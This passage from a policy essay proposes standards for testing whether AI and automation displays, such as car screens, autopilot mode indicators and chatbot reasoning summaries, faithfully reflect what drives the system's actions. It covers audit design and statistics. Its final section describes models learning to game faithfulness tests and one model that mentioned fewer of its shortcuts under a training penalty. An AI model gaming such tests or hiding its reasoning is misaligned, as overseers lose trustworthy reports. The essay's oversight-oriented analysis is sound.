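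Separate sensors are not enough if both systems share a later step. Uber's car at Tempe had both lidar and radar, but its software placed the woman outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. A braking bar that used those predictions would have left her out until then, when stopping in time required braking at more than 6 metres per second squared. A bar that treated every detected object near the road as being in the car's path would have warned the driver much earlier, but also about parked cars and people waiting on the pavement. The bar therefore needs a rule for which objects to count, and that rule can also be wrong.

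EID is easiest to apply where physical laws set the limits. A coding agent has no equivalent of stopping distance, and no formula distinguishes a good repair from a bad one. But some limits on its work don't depend on the model's judgement. If an agent is about to delete 40,000 customer records, ordinary software can count the records, check whether a backup exists and estimate how long restoring them would take. An operator who sees that there is no backup can stop the deletion without reading the agent's reasons. The same approach offers little to someone asking a chatbot for advice about a contract. The main risk there is that the advice is wrong, which no independent instrument measures.

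## Rules for displays and tests that a standard could require

US nuclear guidance addressed the fault in Three Mile Island's indicator lamp within two years of the accident. The guideline remains in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which the commission's staff use to review control rooms. Under the guideline, displays should, where a task requires it, show the actual status of equipment "as opposed to demand status", meaning the state someone has commanded. They should also identify which of the two they show.

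Two other guidelines in the same document would suit AI systems. Each change in a display should correspond to only one state of the plant, so that operators can't read it in two ways. Operators should also have access to the rules or calculations that turn raw data into a picture. With that access, someone could check whether a lorry drawn on a car's screen came from information the planner uses.

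However, the NRC notes in its preface that "The criterion is not a requirement", and reviewers may accept designs that depart from it. The guideline on actual status covers only whether the display matches the plant. A display could meet it even if an automatic controller ignored the correctly displayed reading.

### What the rules for aircraft and cars require

Aviation rules come closer to requiring faithful displays, because an autopilot's mode determines how it responds. Section 25.1329(i) of the US rules for large aircraft, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an indication of the "current mode of operation, including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". It adds that "Selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication." A switch shows what the pilot selected, but the autopilot may have changed mode since then, so the manufacturer has to display the mode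 that is actually in control.

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply with section 25.1329. The agency revised the rule and this guidance to incorporate a safety recommendation, *SE032*, which includes alerting the crew when the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's command. Such an alert would not have gone off at Strasbourg, because the aircraft exactly followed a command that the pilots probably did not intend.

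The main international text for cars that the driver has to supervise, such as Tesla's, is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Its original version, which countries have since amended, requires the car to tell the driver whether assistance is active or on standby, and to warn of failures and of conditions the system can't handle. Messages must be "unambiguous, timely" and must not "lead to confusion". The controls and displays must not cause mode confusion with the car's other systems.

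The regulation describes active mode as generating control outputs, so the mode label has to match the control path. But it also defines active mode as one in which the system "considers itself" to be within its limits. If fog impairs the cameras and the software doesn't detect it, the label "active" is still correct, although the driver has lost some of the assistance. UNECE requires only that the system "aim to" detect such limits, and that the manufacturer document and justify any that the system can't detect.

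The regulation requires one displayed value to affect how the car drives. The car must show the speed limit it has determined for the road, and if that limit falls below the current maximum speed for assisted driving, the car must lower the maximum accordingly. A driver who sees "50" on a road with a limit of 80 can tell why the car slowed, even though the number is wrong.

The rules on driver information contain no equivalent for the vehicles drawn on the screen. Messages must "encourage driver understanding" of the system's intended control outputs, which is a weaker requirement than showing them correctly. The closest provision is the definition of detection range, the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object "and generate a control signal". This definition links detection to control, but it applies to the capabilities a manufacturer declares to the authorities. A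 regulator could apply the same idea to the screen.

### Newer rules for automated driving and AI

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without supervision, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, a draft UN regulation provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

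GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports from the forum's March session that the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. It also describes a proposed explanation of one clause, under which the car would continuously give the user enough information to take over driving, for example through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour. A light can meet that aim without showing what the car perceives or why it acts.

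Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An explanation can help someone interpret an output even if it is wrong about what produced that output, and neither article prescribes a test for such errors.

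IEEE 7001, a technical standard for autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. The EU's aviation safety agency has published guidance on explaining machine-learning systems to the people who work with them. Fitting an explanation to its audience makes it more useful, but doesn't establish that it reflects what drives the system's actions.

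### Declaring where each displayed item comes from

A faithfulness requirement could fill this gap. The rest of this section proposes one that borrows partly from existing rules and the experiments described earlier. No regulator has adopted it.

A standard could first require developers to state the source of everything they display. UNECE already requires carmakers to list and explain every message and signal a system gives in its approval documents, so a regulator could add two columns to that list.

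| Displayed item | Source the developer would declare | Test of its link to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot mode | The variable that selects the control rules | Formal check of every state |
| Lorry drawn ahead | An extra output of the driving network | Matched pairs with and without the lorry |
| "Slowing for a pedestrian" | Text the model writes before its path | Changed reason, compared with a paraphrase |
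| Chatbot's estimate of the user's age | A probe on the model's activations | Removal of the estimate, compared with random removals |
| Reasoning summary | A second model's rewriting of the trace | Planted hints, traced through both texts |
| File name in an action log | The request that opens the file | Inspection of the logging code |

If Tesla had to fill in the second row for its new street view, customers would learn from that declaration alone whether the picture comes from the driving network or from a separate one. A developer could also declare that an item has no demonstrated link to the action. It could then keep the item on the screen but could not describe it as an account of why the system acts.

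Two companies may have to make the declaration together. A UK paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving automated driving systems as separate technical units. A carmaker might then buy the driving system from a supplier and design its own screen. Neither company could test alone whether the screen reflects what controls the car, because the supplier would know how the car is controlled and the carmaker would know what the screen shows.

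### An audit of 100 matched pairs

The standard would require matched pairs for items that claim to explain an action. For example, an auditor could test a driver-assistance system in simulation, where each pair is a scene with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane and the same scene without it. The auditor would leave out scenes in which the car could not physically stop in time.

The auditor also has to define an adequate change of plan before seeing any results. One definition could require the planned path to continue when the scene is empty and to stop short of the obstacle when there is one, braking at no more than 5 metres per second squared. UNECE treats a collision as imminent if braking below that level can't prevent it.

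For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared to stop before an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Without the obstacle, its planned path is 90 metres long. If adding the obstacle shortens the path to 60 metres, the obstacle influences the plan, but the car still hits it. If the path shortens to 35 metres, the change is adequate because the car stops before reaching the obstacle.

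In this audit, the screen shows the obstacle in 98 of the 100 scenes that contain one, and the plan changes adequately in 40 pairs. These totals don't show how often the car responded to an obstacle that was on the screen. The number of pairs with both a correct picture and an adequate plan is at least 98 + 40 − 100 = 38 and at most 40. The auditor therefore has to report the results pair by pair. They might look like this:

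| | Plan changes adequately | Plan does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the screen | 39 | 59 | 98 |
| Obstacle missing from the screen | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The car responded adequately to 39 of the 98 obstacles shown on the screen, or about 40 percent. In the other 59 pairs, a driver would have seen the obstacle on the screen, but the car's planned path ran into it.

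With only 100 pairs, the auditor should also report the uncertainty. For a share p observed in n independent pairs, a common 95 percent interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives a range of 93 to 99 percent for the screen and 31 to 50 percent for the plan. The company may claim that its screen showed about 98 percent of obstacles in simulated scenes of this kind if it also reports that the plan responded adequately in about 40 percent. It may not claim that a driver can rely on the car to brake for what the screen shows.

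The same audit wouldn't show that the car would hit 60 percent of stationary obstacles on real roads, because the auditor chose the scenes and a moving car replans as it approaches. The 98 percent figure also doesn't measure false obstacles, so the auditor needs to count how often the screen draws one in the empty scenes.

The intervals assume that each pair is independent. If the auditor built ten pairs at each of ten sites, pairs from the same site will tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 within sites, the number of independent pairs they are worth is

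100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27

The interval for the plan then widens to 24–59 percent. Adding sites would narrow it much faster than adding pairs at the same sites.

The 60 failures may also have different causes. For example, the plan might have shortened too little in 25 pairs and, in the other 35, changed no more than it does when the model plans the same scene twice. The engineers would then need to strengthen the response in the first group and find out why the obstacle has no detectable effect in the second.

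### Changing the screen when the planner can't change

A company might need months to improve its planner, but it could fix the misleading display sooner. The software could draw every detected vehicle as an outline and fill in only those the car is responding to. A driver who saw only an outline ahead would know to brake.

A simple rule would fill in a vehicle on the display whenever the planned path stops short of it, which requires no access to the network's internal activity. But when the car stops at a red light, the display would also fill in a lorry parked beyond the junction, even though the lorry has nothing to do with the stop. A matched pair of scenes, with and without the lorry, would expose the mistake because the plan would be the same in both.

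Suppose the auditor repeats the test with the new screen. The screen fills in the symbols for 42 obstacles, and 39 of those obstacles cause an adequate change in the car's plan. The filled symbol is then right 93 percent of the time, with an interval from 81 to 98 percent. The car drives no better than before, but the driver can now tell fairly reliably from the screen which obstacles it will brake for. Tesla's manual already makes a similar claim about the objects its display highlights, so the same audit could test that claim.

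### Delay, degraded states and changes nobody requested

An accurate display is of little use if it arrives late. US guidance on cockpit displays, collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), states that delay "should not be excessive" and should take account of how critical the alert is and how quickly the crew must respond. A standard could set a maximum delay for each display. In the earlier example of a lorry ahead, the driver had 1.8 seconds to decide to brake after the cruise control reached its limit. A half-second display lag would use up more than a quarter of that time.

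The age of the plan also matters. In Cercola and colleagues' experiments, Alpamayo-1.5 took 2.3 seconds to produce each plan. With that planner, a screen that refreshed ten times a second could show an obstacle for more than two seconds before any plan took account of it, and for longer if the planner was already computing a plan when the obstacle appeared. The developer should therefore declare the delays of both the display and the planner. If the picture stops updating, the screen should make that obvious, as the NRC recommends for displays that operators can freeze. The cruise-control display that froze in heavy rain would have failed this requirement.

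The duty to announce degraded states has a long history in nuclear plants. The NRC's *Task I.D* records that, after Three Mile Island, regulators recommended studying whether all plants needed displays showing when safety systems were bypassed or inoperable. Car rules already require warnings about detected failures. The weak point is detection, which NHTSA is also examining in its investigation of Tesla, EA26002.

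An evaluator could test detection by adding fog gradually to a simulated drive. The evaluator would record when the network stops reliably detecting stationary cars and when the alert appears:

warning time = time of first unreliable detection − time of alert

A positive result means the alert came first. The standard could require this result to exceed the time drivers need to take over. It would also have to limit false alarms, because otherwise a developer could pass by showing the alert all the time. The NRC similarly notes that poorly chosen values for triggering a change of status can produce frequent false indications or leave a serious condition undetected.

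The system should also announce changes that the user did not request. The aviation rule on "reversions" covers an autopilot that switches to another mode, and UNECE asks for at least three seconds' notice, where possible, before a car starts a manoeuvre on its own initiative. For chatbots that switch between models, the standard could require the label suggested earlier on each reply. Advance notice would be pointless, because the user can read the label with the reply.

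### An independent source for safety limits

The standard could require a braking bar that serves as an independent check on the driving network to use at least one sensor and one calculation that the network does not share. If a developer can't provide them, it should declare that the limit is not independent. As a precedent, guidance collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation recommends alerting the crew when displayed information no longer meets the required level of integrity, particularly when it comes to depend on a single sensor or loses its independence.

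An evaluator can test the claim by hiding a lorry from the driving network while leaving it on the simulated road. The car should fail to brake, and the bar should keep rising. If the bar falls to zero, the two systems share the part that failed.

This test has to cover faults in the later software as well as in the sensors, because the two systems may share either. An independent instrument can also be wrong, so the display should show any disagreement between the two sources instead of an average, since an average of "no lorry" and "lorry at 60 metres" describes neither possibility.

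### Repeating the tests after an update

An audit applies to one version of a system. Retraining can change which facts control the action without changing how the screen looks, and the change may affect only some situations. UNECE already defines an identifier for the software relevant to a car's approval. A standard could attach each audit result to that identifier and require a new audit whenever the network's weights change.

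The evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same pairs. Suppose the new version plans adequately in 46 pairs instead of 40. If ten pairs improved and four got worse, the result is weaker than it looks, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. The engineers should still examine the four pairs that got worse, since customers may have learned to rely on the car in those situations.

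A minor update, such as a change of icon colour, may need only a check of the display code, but a new driving network needs the full audit, including fresh scenes.

### Cost and trade secrecy

Much of the computation for an audit takes little time, though developers will object to the cost. An audit of 100 pairs of scenes, with six plans for each scene, requires 1,200 plans. At 2.3 seconds per plan, one computer could produce them in 46 minutes.

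Strong claims need more pairs. If every pair passes, the number needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below f is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

Showing a failure rate below 5 percent requires 59 pairs, below 1 percent requires 299, and below 0.1 percent requires 2,995. Testing 2,995 pairs would take the same computer only about 23 hours.

Building realistic scenes costs far more, and simulations in which the car moves and replans take longer to run, so the objection is partly valid for small companies. But carmakers already have to test their systems on tracks and public roads for approval, and UNECE sets out principles for judging whether simulations are credible. Tesla has described a simulator that can alter a single vehicle in a recorded drive. A standard could also limit the full audit to displays that people use when deciding whether to intervene, which would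 exempt displays such as a joke in a coding agent's thinking indicator from testing on 2,995 matched pairs.

Trade secrecy is harder to settle. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's supervised driving software under Regulation 171 in April 2026, then sealed its safety review at Tesla's request (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). In two US crash reports, Tesla also withheld the account of the crash, the software version and the operating-area field as confidential business information.

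An auditor can run a matched-pair audit without the company's source code or model weights, by supplying the scenes and recording the screen and the planned path. On a test track, the auditor could measure the car's motion instead of the planned path. The published result could consist of the types of scene, the number of pairs, the four counts in the table and the software version.

The version number has to be public. If a company publishes audits by version but withholds the version involved in a crash, nobody outside the company can tell whether the audit applied to that car. Some tests, such as removing a fact from a network's internal activity, require deeper access. Auditors could run those on site under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the counts.

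### Clutter and tuning to the test

More information on a screen can distract the person who needs it. UNECE doesn't count the dashboard as an area a driver needs to watch in order to drive. At more than 10 kilometres per hour, the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking elsewhere. If a display takes six seconds to understand, the car will therefore prompt the driver to look away before they have understood it.

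Most of the proposed information, including the declared sources and the audit results, belongs in documents for regulators, engineers and interested customers. On the screen, drivers would see only whether each vehicle is outlined or filled, and an occasional alert.

Industrial displays already combine such facts in one symbol. AVEVA's *Valve Status by Color symbol component* (2024) describes a valve icon whose fill colours show both the requested and the actual state. A compact symbol can still fail if people don't notice the difference, as may have happened with the two number formats at Strasbourg. The NRC points out that an unambiguous link between display and process is of little use if operators can't readily perceive it. The standard should therefore also require a test in which ordinary users say which of several displayed vehicles the car will brake for.

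The most serious objection to any published test is that developers will tune their systems to pass it. Some tuning would be welcome, because training a car to stop for more kinds of obstacle in more places makes the car safer and its screen more faithful. Tuning becomes a problem when the network learns to recognise the test scenes.

Auditors can check whether a system has been fitted to the published test by keeping some scenes secret and replacing them after each use. If a car passes 95 of 100 published pairs of scenes but only 55 of 100 secret pairs of the same difficulty, the published score no longer measures how it drives. The secret scenes should include parked cars that don't require braking, because a network could otherwise pass by stopping for everything.

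A developer could also raise the display's score by changing the display instead of the driving. Suppose the company in the audit hides every obstacle its planner ignores. The screen now shows 39 obstacles, the car brakes for all of them, and the display scores 100 percent. But the car still ignores 60 obstacles, and an engineer looking at the screen can no longer tell that it detected 59 of them. The standard should therefore require companies to report the share of obstacles detected and the share acted on, alongside the display score.

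Tuning can do more harm with written reasons. If a developer rewards a model for reasons that pass a faithfulness test, the model may learn to write whatever passes, much as Google's accidental penalty led a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. Developers can use the test results to choose between training methods or to decide whether to release a model, but they should not reward the text based on its score.
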